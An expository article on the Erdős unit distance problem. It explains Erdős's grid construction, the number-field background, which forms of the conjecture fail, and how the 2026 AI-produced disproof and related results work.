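# What the 2026 AI disproof settles and leaves open in the Erdős unit distance problem

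## The unit distance problem and Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 in *On Sets of Distances of n Points*, and it became one of the best-known questions in combinatorial geometry. He found that a square grid drawn at a carefully chosen scale gives many such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Most mathematicians who worked on the problem agreed with him for the next eighty years. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture with point sets that eventually beat the grid by a factor of a fixed power of n. Those point sets generalise the grid and are hard to understand without it.

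### Counting pairs

Two points form a unit-distance pair if they are exactly 1 apart. The quantity u(n) is the largest number of unit-distance pairs that n points in the plane can have, counting each pair once.

Three points can form an equilateral triangle, so u(3) = 3. Four points cannot all be at distance 1 from one another, so u(4) is less than 6, and two equilateral triangles that share a side show that it is 5. A regular hexagon and its centre give u(7) = 12. Exact values for larger sets are harder to find. Alexeev, Mixon and Parshall (2024), in *The Erdős unit distance problem for small point sets*, settled the cases from 16 to 21 points by computer. The last of these, u(21) = 57, took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and for 22 points they could only narrow the answer to 60 or 61.

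Nobody expects a formula for u(n), so the interesting question is how fast it grows. A row of n points, each one unit from the next, has n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2n such pairs, because every point away from the border has a neighbour to its right and another above it. The triangular lattice, the pattern of racked billiard balls, has about 3n, because each point away from the border has six neighbours and each pair involves two points.

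Erdős proved that if no two points in a set of n points are less than 1 apart, the segments joining pairs at distance exactly 1 never cross. Euler's formula for networks without crossings then limits the number of these pairs to 3n − 6. Any set with more unit distances than the triangular lattice must have some points less than 1 apart.

One simple way to do this is to take any point set and add a copy of it, shifted by one unit in a new direction. This doubles both the number of points and the number of unit-distance pairs, and adds a new pair for each original point and its copy. Starting from a single point, twenty rounds give a little over a million points, with ten pairs for every point. In general, this yields ½ n log₂ n pairs, so u(n) grows faster than any fixed multiple of n.

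### Comparing growth rates

The notation u(n) = O(n^(4/3)) means that u(n) is at most some fixed multiple of n^(4/3) for all large n. The symbol o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to 0 as n grows, so n^(1+o(1)) covers n, n log n, and any other function that eventually stays below n^1.01, n^1.001 and every other fixed power of n with an exponent above 1. Logarithms are natural unless a base is given.

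*Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page in an online catalogue of mathematical constants, defines the growth exponent of the problem as the limit superior of log u(n) / log n. Equivalently, it is the smallest α such that, for every ε > 0, u(n) is below n^(α+ε) for all large enough n. Constant and logarithmic factors do not affect the exponent. The copying trick and the row of points both show only that it is at least 1.

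Erdős's grid gives n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for a positive constant c. Since log log n tends to infinity, the exponent tends to 1, so the grid too shows only that the growth exponent is at least 1. But log log n grows slowly, from about 2.6 when n is a million to only 5.4 when n is 10^100. The table shows how many pairs per point each rate would give, with c = log 2, roughly 0.693.

| n | exponent of the grid rate | grid rate, per point | n^1.01, per point | n^(4/3), per point |
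|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1.264 | 38 | 1.15 | 100 |
| 10^12 | 1.209 | 321 | 1.32 | 10,000 |
| 10^100 | 1.127 | 5.5 × 10^12 | 10 | 2.2 × 10^33 |
| 10^1000 | 1.090 | 3.4 × 10^89 | 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^333 |
| 10^(10^30) | 1.0099 | 10^(9.9 × 10^27) | 10^(10^28) | 10^(3.3 × 10^29) |

n^1.01 overtakes the grid rate only when log n passes 2^100, when n has more than 5 × 10^29 digits. Beating n^1.01 at some particular n is therefore easy, since a modest grid does it. Erdős's conjecture ruled out a fixed exponent above 1 that holds for arbitrarily large n.

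### Building the grid

Erdős justified the lower bound in a single line, citing "well known theorems" about sums of two squares. William Gasarch's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), links to ChatGPT's *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, which fills in the steps.

Dividing all the coordinates of a point set by √m turns every pair of points at distance √m into a pair at distance 1. So it is enough to take a grid of points with whole-number coordinates and look for the distance that occurs most often.

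Let the grid have L points along each side, where L is √n rounded down. Two grid points that differ by the integer vector (a, b) are at distance √m exactly when a² + b² = m. Let r₂(m) be the number of such vectors, counting different signs and orders separately. If √m is at most L/10, each of these vectors leads from at least (9L/10)² grid points to another grid point. This gives at least 0.81 · L² · r₂(m) pairs, but it counts each pair twice, once from each end, so the grid has at least 0.4 · n · r₂(m) pairs at distance √m, up to rounding. If n is not a perfect square, the leftover points can be placed far away without affecting these pairs.

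The remaining problem is purely arithmetic. We need to find a number m, no bigger than about n/100, that is a sum of two squares in as many ways as possible.

The prime factors of m determine r₂(m). A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so a sum of two squares never leaves remainder 3. Primes such as 3, 7 and 11 are therefore not sums of two squares, and including them as factors of m does not increase r₂(m). Every prime that leaves remainder 1, such as 5, 13, 17, 29 or 37, is a sum of two squares, by a theorem of Fermat. When m is a product of k different such primes, r₂(m) = 4 · 2^k, so each additional prime doubles r₂(m).

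With one prime, 5 = 1² + 2², and the eight vectors are (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1). With two, 65 = 5 · 13 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives 16 vectors. With three, 1105 = 5 · 13 · 17 has four different expressions:

- 4² + 33²
- 9² + 32²
- 12² + 31²
- 23² + 24²

Each of them accounts for eight vectors, 32 in all.

For example, a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points has 1,998,000 pairs at its basic spacing, while the distance √1105, about 33 steps, occurs 15,333,376 times. Including the next prime, 29, raises m to 32,045 and the number of vectors to 64, and the distance √32045 occurs 25,063,376 times, or about 25 pairs per point. Including the prime after that, 37, would double the number of vectors again, but the distance would be about 1,089 steps, longer than the side of the grid, and the count would fall sharply.

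That is the whole trade-off: each new prime doubles the number of directions and uses up room. The k-th prime of the right kind has size roughly k log k, so the logarithm of the product of the first k of them is roughly k log k as well. This has to stay below log n, which leaves space for about log n / log log n primes. Then 2^k is about n^(log 2 / log log n), and so

u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c/log log n).

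In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that c can be arbitrarily close to log 2. The losses in the argument, such as the factor 0.4 and the requirement that √m be at most a tenth of the side, reduce the constant only slightly.

Choosing an m with repeated prime factors can help for a particular n, but it does not change the growth rate. The number 325 = 5² · 13 has 24 representations, more than 65 and fewer than 1105. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a human-checked account of the AI proof with comments by nine mathematicians, includes a remark by Victor Wang that r₂(m) never exceeds m^(o(1)). A square grid of whole-number points, at any scale, therefore cannot reach a fixed exponent above 1.

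### The grid as a number system

The formula 4 · 2^k is easier to understand if we treat the points of the grid as complex numbers. The point (a, b) becomes a + bi, where i is a square root of −1, and the grid becomes a piece of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. If w = a + bi and w̄ is its mirror image a − bi, then w · w̄ = a² + b². Counting the ways to write m as a sum of two squares is therefore the same as counting the Gaussian integers w with w · w̄ = m.

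Among the Gaussian integers 5 is no longer prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Likewise, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a w with w · w̄ = 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which correspond again to the two expressions 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². The other two choices give the mirror images of these numbers. Multiplying each result by 1, i, −1 or −i rotates it by zero, one, two or three quarter turns, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible values of w. With k such primes, there are 2^k choices of factors and the same four rotations. A prime like 7 is useless here because it stays prime among the Gaussian integers, which leaves no choice of factor.

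Scaling the repeated distance to 1 gives another view of the grid argument. The quotient (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5, a complex number of absolute value 1 whose denominator is only 5. The argument amounts to finding many such numbers with a common denominator and using them as steps of length 1 between the points.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine commentators, notes that once one thinks of the grid as the Gaussian integers, "one has an algebraic structure that can be generalized". Describing this generalisation requires a few terms from algebraic number theory.

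A number field extends the rational numbers with roots of a polynomial. Adding i gives the field Q(i), whose elements are a + bi with a and b rational. Each element has two rational coordinates, so the field has degree 2. Adding √3 as well gives elements a + bi + c√3 + di√3, and the degree is 4. Each number field contains a ring of integers, which is analogous to the whole numbers within the fractions. It consists of the elements that are roots of some polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. The ring of integers of Q(i) is the Gaussian integers.

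Factorisation in the larger fields is not always unique. If we add a square root of −5 to the rationals, the ring of integers consists of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are ordinary integers. In this ring, 6 equals both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. Number theorists restore uniqueness by factorising ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a collection of integers of the field that is closed under addition and under multiplication by every integer of the field, such as all the multiples of 2. A prime ideal is, roughly, one that does not factor any further, and every non-zero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way, apart from the order. Both factorisations of 6 come from the same product of four prime ideals, grouped into different pairs.

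However, some ideals are not the multiples of any single number. Two ideals are of the same kind if multiplying one by an element of the field gives the other, and the field's class number is the number of kinds it has. It is 1 when factorisation is unique, as in the Gaussian integers, and 2 in the example with √−5.

This matters for unit distances because the construction needs a number, but in a general field, choosing one factor from each mirror-image pair produces an ideal. The more kinds of ideal there are, the fewer choices are guaranteed to be usable. Alon and colleagues account for this by dividing the number of choices by the class number. They treat Erdős's grid as the case of Q(i), where the class number is 1 and no choices are lost.

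Will Sawin, also one of the nine, works through the obvious attempt to improve on Q(i) with another field. He fixes a field of a suitable kind, takes all its integers up to some large size, and chooses the primes as well as possible, but gets Erdős's rate again. Tao reaches the same conclusion in a post on What's new, where he finds that c never exceeds log 2 as long as the degree of the field stays fixed. Anyone who had tried a few other fields would have got the impression that the grid was the best possible.

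### What was known before May 2026

The grid gave the best lower bound, and nobody had improved its rate since 1946. Erdős had proved an upper bound of order n^(3/2) in the same paper, and Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered it to order n^(4/3) in 1984. Later work improved only the constant in front. The growth exponent therefore lay between 1 and 4/3. For a million points the two bounds are still fairly close, since the grid gives 25 pairs per point and the upper bound is a constant times 100 pairs per point.

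Hardly anybody thought the truth was in the middle. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, writes in the collection by Alon and colleagues that Erdős held to his conjecture consistently, and that most of the human effort probably went into proving it. Gowers admits that trying to disprove it never occurred to him. His reason was Erdős's related question about how few different distances n points can determine. If no distance can occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, then the roughly n²/2 pairs among n points must determine at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved this lower bound by other means, and it seemed likely that the unit distance conjecture would be proved in time. This is thin evidence, since a false statement can have true consequences.

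A more technical argument for the conjecture came from other ways of measuring length. A norm is a rule that assigns lengths to vectors, and ordinary Euclidean length is one example. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann proved that for most norms on the plane, in a precise sense of "most", n points have at most n log₂ n unit-distance pairs, well within the bound Erdős conjectured. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, the notes to a formal statement of the disproof, Morrison gives this theorem as part of the reason people believed the conjecture. But Euclidean length was already known to be atypical in this respect. For a million points, n log₂ n is just under 20 million, while the 1,000 by 1,000 grid has 25 million pairs at distance √32045.

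## Which of Erdős's statements the counterexample refutes

Erdős stated his conjecture about u(n) several times over fifty years, not always in the same form. In the near-linear form, u(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)), so the growth exponent is 1. In the sharp form, u(n) is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C, which matches the grid's growth rate except for the size of the constant. The sharp form implies the near-linear form, because C/log log n tends to 0 for any fixed C, but the near-linear form does not imply the sharp form. A disproof of the near-linear form therefore disproves both, while a disproof of the sharp form would not by itself disprove the near-linear form.

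### What Erdős wrote and what he offered

The 1946 paper states the conjecture in its near-linear form. After proving his lower and upper bounds, Erdős added a single sentence, beginning "It seems likely that", which suggests that u(n) is less than n^(1+ε). In a post on Computational Complexity, Gasarch takes this to mean for every ε > 0, which is the near-linear form.

Erdős began offering prizes much later. In *Some of My Favourite Problems Which Recently Have Been Solved*, Erdős (1982) wrote that the grid probably gives the right order of magnitude, and offered $300 for a proof or disproof. He added that he "would pay already for" an upper bound of n^(1+ε) for every ε, so he knew he had two conjectures of different strength. *Problem #90* on Bloom's website, as it stood in January 2026, also lists offers of $250 for the near-linear bound, from papers of 1983 and 1985. In *Some of My Favourite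 Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry*, Erdős (1995) made his last and highest offer, $500 for "a proof or disproof" of the sharp form, which he said he had conjectured in 1946.

His surveys are unreliable on such details. The passage with the $500 offer gives n^(5/4+ε) as the best upper bound so far, but no one has proved a bound that strong. In the 1982 survey he warned that he was writing in a hurry and largely from memory. Later authors often repeat the 1946 date for the sharp form, as Morrison does in the notes to the formal statement.

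In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Bloom describes both the $300 and the $500 prizes as rewards for settling the near-linear form. Because Erdős was willing to pay for a disproof, Bloom concludes that "the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem". The printed offer of 1995 is for the sharp form, but Bloom's conclusion holds either way because the model's result refutes both forms. Taken literally, the 1995 offer was also $500 for a much weaker counterexample.

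Bloom also cites Erdős's 1990 remark that the near-linear bound, if true, would be "very difficult to prove." He wonders whether Erdős thought he might be missing something.

### The theorem of May 2026

The result, in the wording of Alon and colleagues, is this:

For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large finite sets of points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs, where n is the number of points in the set.

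OpenAI's paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026), contains the equivalent statement that, for some fixed δ > 0, u(n) is at least n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n.

The same ε must work for every set in the sequence, however large. If ε could change from set to set, Erdős's grid would already meet this condition. The 1,000 by 1,000 grid has roughly n^1.23 unit distances, but the exponent falls towards 1 as the grid grows. In the new sets, it never falls below 1 + ε. The proof gives a very small ε, though mathematicians soon found larger values.

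The counterexample directly refutes the near-linear form. That form implies that u(n) is below n^(1+ε/2) for all sufficiently large n, but the sequence contains arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs.

The sharp form fails for every constant C, however large. The bound n^(1+C/log log n) is smaller than n^(1+ε) once log log n exceeds C/ε, so every set in the sequence beyond that point violates it.

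OpenAI's model received the question in the sharp form. The prompt asked it either to prove that a suitable C exists or to show that none does. The model first proved the fixed power, which was more than the prompt asked for, and then compared it with C/log log n in the last lines of its answer to show that no suitable C exists. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 90*, an entry in a collection of conjectures written for computer proof checkers, also uses the sharp form as its formal statement. It marks that statement false and gives the stronger result in a comment.

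### Breaking only the sharp form

Many growth rates lie between the grid's rate and a fixed power of n. One is n^(1+log log log n/log log n). The table compares how much its exponent exceeds 1 with how much the exponent in the sharp form with C = 1 does.

| log log n | sharp form, C = 1 | log log log n / log log n | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0461 | 4.6 |
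| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00691 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0000138 | 13.8 |

The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so a function u(n) with this growth would violate the sharp form for every constant C. But the excess itself tends to 0, so the near-linear form would still hold.

A real theorem of this kind appeared on the website of the AI company Anthropic. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* contains a proof that, for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n,

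u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c · log log log n/log log n).

According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the Claude Mythos proof came out of a test at Anthropic following OpenAI's success. Anthropic staff gave the problem to separate instances of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Mythos. The instances worked out possible approaches, one of them summarised these, and further instances worked independently from the summary. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, prepared the published version. Sholto Douglas, an engineer at the company, called the proof "cute" and "simple". Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians in the collection on OpenAI's proof, called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. The Decoder adds that Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

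The Anthropic construction gets its unit steps from a different place than the grid does. In the grid, scaled so that the repeated distance is 1, the steps are fractions such as (3 + 4i)/5. Here they need no denominators. Among ordinary whole numbers, x² + y² = 1 has only the four solutions (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). But if we add the fourth root of 2 to the rationals and call it s, so that s² = √2, there is a new solution,

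x = 2√2 − 3, y = 2s(√2 − 1),

or roughly (−0.17, 0.99). Both coordinates are integers of the enlarged field. Every power of the complex number x + yi also has absolute value 1 and coordinates of the same kind, so this one solution yields infinitely many.

Embeddings limit how many powers of x + yi the construction can use. An embedding of a number field is a way of reading its elements as real or complex numbers, and a field usually has several. Replacing s with i times s, another fourth root of 2, gives a different embedding, in which √2 becomes −√2 and x becomes about −5.83. Up to a factor of ½, the coordinates of the construction's points are field integers of size at most M in every embedding. High powers of x + yi are still steps of length 1 in the plane, but in the other embedding they soon become too big to use. The number that fit is only proportional to log M.

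Larger fields have more independent solutions. The fields in the Anthropic paper have d/4 of them, where d is the degree, which gives about (log M)^(d/4) steps. The number of points n is about M^(2d). Both estimates are off by factors exponential in d, which the paper controls through its choice of fields. Setting M = d² makes the logarithm of the number of steps about (d/4) · log log d and log n about 4d · log d. The excess in the exponent is the first divided by the second. Since log log n is about log d, this is a constant times (log log log n)/(log log n).

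With the proof's constant, 1/192, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the grid rate (with c = log 2) only when n has more than 10^(10^57) digits.

The choice of M seems to be the only obstacle to a full disproof by this construction. The paper's estimates still work if M is a large constant and only d grows, since (log M)^(d/4) still outweighs the losses when log M is large enough. Both the logarithm of the number of pairs per point and log n are then proportional to d, so their quotient stays above a fixed positive number, which would refute the near-linear form as well. With M = d², however, the exponent is 1 + o(1), as noted in the paper's introduction, and the closing remarks mention only a possible gain of a further iterated logarithm.

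Levent Alpöge deliberately gave up the fixed power to get a one-page argument with more elementary ingredients. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a version of his proof that a computer has checked line by line. He builds his fields by adding i and the square roots of g primes to the rationals, and produces the steps from t further primes of the kind that help in the grid. The exponent then exceeds 1 by at least a constant divided by log t, while log log n grows in proportion to g. For any given C, taking g to be a large enough multiple of log t makes the excess larger than C/log log n. But this guaranteed excess shrinks to 0 as t grows, so Alpöge's theorem, too, leaves open whether the growth exponent is 1.

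### Is the unit distance problem solved?

Many people said that AI had solved the problem. On the day of the announcement, Gowers (2026) wrote in *AI solves the Erdős unit distance problem* that "AI has now solved a major open problem". Ars Technica ran the headline *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), and OpenAI itself wrote of "a proof resolving the open problem".

Whether this is right depends on which question is taken as the problem. *Problem #90* on Bloom's website is whether the sharp form is true, and the answer is no. But in a standard book on open problems in the field, Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach ask, "How often can the same distance occur among n points in the plane?" Nobody can answer that question yet, even roughly.

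Erdős's conjecture is false in both forms. The square grid is also not asymptotically optimal, because for infinitely many n the best point sets beat its rate by a factor close to n^ε or larger, for some fixed ε > 0. This does not give a better arrangement of a thousand or a million points. How fast u(n) grows remains open. The growth exponent is greater than 1 and at most 4/3, and the counterexample does not lower that upper bound.

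The Mathematical Association of America's report, *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, also overstates the theorem by giving the new lower bound for all sufficiently large numbers of points. OpenAI proved it only for infinitely many.

The three questions are easy to confuse because a proof of the sharp form would have answered all of them. It would have shown that the conjecture is true, that the grid is optimal up to the constant in the exponent, and that u(n) grows at the grid's rate. Unlike a disproof, which needs only examples, a proof would also have had to cover every possible point set.

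Gowers first heard of the result on a video call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and thought that the model had proved the near-linear bound. He expected such a proof to need a major new idea, so he spent the evening adjusting to the possibility that AI might soon leave mathematicians with nothing to do. The next morning he learned that the result was a counterexample, which he describes as "a big relief".

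Bloom was also less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample. He suspects that some geometers will be a little disappointed, since a proof would probably have required new geometric tools or revealed hidden structure in sets with many unit distances, and the counterexample did neither.

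## How the counterexample counts unit distances

When scaled correctly, Erdős's grid has many steps of length 1, each of which leads from most points in the grid to another. The counterexample also uses a set of points with many such steps. Alon and colleagues divide its proof into two lemmas. The arithmetic lemma finds the steps in a number field, and the geometric lemma uses them to construct a planar point set with many unit-distance pairs. Arul Shankar, another of the nine commentators, points out that Erdős kept the field fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger fields.

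### Steps of length 1

Dividing the grid point 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is a step of length 1. Twelve fractions of the form (a + bi)/5, with a and b integers, have length 1. Four of them are 1, i, −1 and −i. The other eight are (3 + 4i)/5, its mirror image (3 − 4i)/5, and their quarter turns.

Powers of (3 + 4i)/5 also have absolute value 1, but their denominators grow quickly. The square is already (−7 + 24i)/25. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's reasoning, gives 4(2m + 1) as the number of steps that a denominator of 5^m allows. For m = 10, that is 84 steps with a denominator of almost ten million.

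Using several primes is much more efficient. The prime 13 gives (3 + 2i)/(3 − 2i) = (5 + 12i)/13. Multiplying this by (3 + 4i)/5 gives (−33 + 56i)/65, and multiplying its mirror image by the same number gives (63 − 16i)/65. For each prime, we can use its quotient, the quotient's mirror image, or neither, so a denominator of 65 allows 4 · 3 · 3 = 36 steps, and a denominator of 1105 = 5 · 13 · 17 allows 108. But each further prime is larger than the last, which limits the grid.

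A larger field gets more steps out of the same prime. If we add √3 to the Gaussian field, 13 factors as (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and each of these factors splits again into a mirror-image pair. So 13 now supplies two pairs instead of one. One of the new steps is

w = (21 + 2√3 + (14 − 3√3)i)/26.

The squares of the numerator's two parts are 453 + 84√3 and 223 − 84√3, which add up to 676 = 26², so the step has length 1. Half the numerator is still an integer of the field, so the fraction can be written with denominator 13. This field has twelve roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1) in place of the four quarter turns, so a denominator of 13 allows 12 · 3 · 3 = 108 steps, compared with 12 among the Gaussian fractions.

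The same count appears in sums of two squares. Among ordinary whole numbers, 676 = 4 · 13² is a sum of two squares in 12 ways, counting signs and orders separately. There are 108 ways if we can also square numbers of the form a + b√3, with a and b whole numbers. Alon and colleagues derive from the proof that, for suitable whole numbers D, the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares grows exponentially with the degree of the field along an infinite sequence of fields. But in any single field, it grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of D.

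### From the plane to many dimensions

In larger fields, we also can't simply take all the points in a disc, because there may be infinitely many. A disc contains only finitely many Gaussian integers, since different ones are at least 1 apart. But the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 with whole-number coefficients are dense in the plane, so every disc contains infinitely many of them. For example, the powers of 2 − √3 all have this form, and the first three are about 0.27, 0.07 and 0.02.

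The other embedding of the field separates these numbers. It replaces √3 with −√3, so 2 − √3 becomes 2 + √3, or about 3.73, and the higher powers become 13.9, 52.0 and so on. Numbers that are close together in one embedding are far apart in the other. If we record each number by its values in both embeddings, we get a point with two complex coordinates, and these points stay apart.

A field of degree 2f with no real embeddings has 2f complex embeddings, which form f mirror-image pairs. Choosing one embedding from each pair turns each element of the field into a list of f complex numbers. The integers of the field then form a lattice in f complex dimensions, a set of points that is closed under addition and subtraction and has finitely many points in any bounded region.

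To build the planar set, we shift the lattice, keep the points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R, and project them onto one coordinate. No two points project to the same place in the plane, because the difference of two distinct points is a non-zero element of the field and so is non-zero in every embedding.

A useful step must have absolute value 1 in the coordinate we keep. It must also be small in all the others, or adding it would move most points outside the window. The step w above meets both conditions. In the other embedding it becomes (21 − 2√3 + (14 + 3√3)i)/26, which also has absolute value 1 because the √3 terms cancel as before.

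In a CM field, an element w with absolute value 1 in one embedding has absolute value 1 in all of them. A CM ("complex multiplication") field has no real embeddings and is formed by adding one square root to a field whose embeddings are all real. For example, adding i = √−1 to the field with √3 gives a CM field. Every CM field has an operation c that becomes complex conjugation in each embedding. The absolute value of w is therefore 1 in a given embedding exactly when w · c(w) = 1, and this equation is the same for every embedding.

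Fields of other kinds do not guarantee this, so Anthropic's construction can use only a limited number of powers of each solution. Alon and colleagues add that if a field is closed under conjugation but is neither a CM field nor entirely real, a fixed denominator allows infinitely many numbers of absolute value 1 in the plane. Their lemma does not bound the size of those numbers elsewhere.

A drawback of CM fields is that their only integers of absolute value 1 are roots of unity, which are too few to matter. The counterexample's steps therefore need denominators, unlike Anthropic's.

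### From steps to pairs

The geometric lemma, Lemma 2.1 in the paper by Alon and colleagues, applies to any lattice in f complex dimensions that stays injective when we keep one coordinate. Three numbers describe the lattice:

- u measures the supply of steps. The lattice contains at least u^f points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. (This u is a plain number, unlike the function u(n).)
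- δ measures the spacing and is at most 1. Every non-zero lattice point has at least one coordinate of absolute value δ or more.
- v measures how skewed the lattice is. If V is the volume of space per lattice point, then v is at least V^(1/f)/δ².

The lemma states that for every R ≥ 2, some shifted copy of the lattice gives a planar set of n points with E unit-distance pairs, where

2E ≥ (πuR²/(4vδ²))^f and n ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f.

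The first inequality comes from averaging over shifts of the lattice. The average number of lattice points in the smaller window of radius R − 1 is the window's volume divided by V, so at least one shift puts at least that many points there. Adding any of the u^f steps to a point in the smaller window gives a point in the larger one, because no coordinate grows by more than 1. The number of points in the smaller window times the number of steps is a lower bound for 2E, since this product counts each pair at most twice, once from each end. The 4 in the formula comes from replacing R − 1 with R/2, which is no larger.

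The second inequality is a packing bound. Each point in the window is the center of a product of discs of radius δ/2, one disc in each coordinate. These regions do not overlap, because any two points differ by at least δ in some coordinate. They all fit inside a window of radius 3R/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (3R/δ)^(2f) points, which is the bound in the lemma.

The lower bound for 2E exceeds the upper bound for n exactly when

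u > 36v/π.

Both R and δ cancel out of this condition. They return in the exponent, which for R = 2 satisfies

log(2E)/log n ≥ 1 + log(πu/(36v))/log(36/δ²).

The dimension f no longer appears. If u, v and δ stay fixed while f grows, the point sets become arbitrarily large and the exponent stays at or above a fixed number greater than 1. For example, if u is twice the threshold and δ is 10^−100, the exponent is about 1.0015 whether f is ten or a billion. A very small δ makes the gain small but does not eliminate it, so the steps can have an enormous denominator as long as it is the same for every field in the sequence.

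In the grid, a useful step leads from most points to another point of the set, but in the counterexample's planar sets the argument guarantees this only for a tiny share of the points for any given step. The share is small because in many dimensions nearly all of a window's volume lies close to its edge. With R = 2 and f = 10, the smaller window has only about a millionth of the volume of the larger one. The proof still works because the number of steps grows faster than this share shrinks. We could widen the window until a given step worked for most points, but R would have to grow in proportion to f. Then log n would grow like f log f, and the gain in the exponent would shrink like 1/log f, which is the grid's rate apart from the constant.

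The exact threshold results partly from bounding E and n separately. Since v is at least π/4, the condition always requires u > 9. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* instead compares the number of pairs with the number of points in the same shifted copy of the lattice. The volume per point then cancels, and any fixed u > 1 is enough if R is large. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, makes the same comparison with sharper estimates.

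### Finding the steps

Sawin also gives an intuitive reason why a CM field should contain many steps. The squared length w · c(w) of an element w lies in the smaller, real field, which has half the degree. Because there are fewer possible squared lengths than elements, many elements can share one, and dividing those elements by their common length gives steps of length 1. In Erdős's case, the elements are Gaussian integers and their squared lengths are whole numbers.

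The arithmetic lemma, Lemma 2.2, counts the available ideals. Let P₁, …, P_s be distinct prime ideals in a field K, none equal to its own mirror image or another's, and let k₁, …, k_s be positive whole numbers. For each j, we can form k_j + 1 different products of k_j factors, where each factor is P_j or its mirror image, because the number of factors equal to P_j can be anything from 0 to k_j. Choosing one product for each j and multiplying them together gives (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) ⋯ (k_s + 1) different ideals. Each of these ideals, multiplied by its own mirror image, gives the same ideal Q.

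In the Gaussian integers, each of these ideals consists of the multiples of one number, so we could use those numbers directly. In a general field K, we first sort the ideals into h(K) classes, where h(K) is the class number. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least 1/h(K) of the ideals.

We fix one ideal in this class. Every other ideal I in the class is α times the fixed one, for some element α of the field. Both ideals give Q when multiplied by their mirror images, so α times its mirror image ᾱ must be a unit, meaning an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer.

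For the Gaussian integers the only positive unit that is a rational number is 1, so α already has absolute value 1. In a larger field the product could be a number such as 7 + 4√3, whose reciprocal is 7 − 4√3, and α would then have the wrong length. Dividing by the conjugate repairs this. The quotient w = α/ᾱ always has absolute value 1, whatever the unit was. Different ideals I give different steps w, because the ideal belonging to w is the square of the one belonging to α. No step has a denominator worse than Q², so one whole number clears all the denominators. The result is

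number of steps ≥ (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1) ⋯ (k_s + 1)/h(K).

The ratio helps, for example, in the field with √−5, where factorisation is not unique. The ideal of multiples of 3 splits there into a prime ideal P and its mirror image. Neither consists of the multiples of a single number a + b√−5, because that number would have squared length a² + 5b² = 3, which has no solution in whole numbers. But the two ideals belong to the same class, so their ratio is generated by a single number, (2 + √−5)/3, whose absolute value is 1 because 2² + 5 = 3².

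The lemma's bound is loose in small cases. For the prime 5 in the Gaussian integers with k = 1, it guarantees two steps with denominator 25, but there are 20. This does not affect the disproof, which only requires the number of steps to grow by a large enough factor each time f increases by 1.

Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had already published this use of the pigeonhole principle in 2007, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They studied the ℓ-torsion of the ideal class group, which consists of the classes whose ℓ-th power is trivial. They took ℓ-th powers of small split primes. If two of these powers were in the same class, their ratio would give a field element that is small in every embedding and has a small denominator. No such element exists when the primes are small enough, so the powers must lie in many different classes, which limits the size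 of the torsion.

*Counting problems (2022)*, a survey, credits Ellenberg and Venkatesh's criterion with most of the significant recent progress on such bounds, and *A short remark on the ℓ-torsion part of class groups (2026)* describes it as the most important tool. But as Alon and colleagues note, Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one element and cared about the exact size of its denominator. The unit distance problem needs a great many elements, and any fixed denominator works.

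### Combining the two lemmas

Suppose a prime number p splits completely in a CM field of degree 2f, meaning it factors into 2f different prime ideals. These form f complex-conjugate pairs. Using the same exponent k for every pair gives (k + 1)^f ideals, so the number of ideals, before losses, grows exponentially with f, as the geometric lemma requires.

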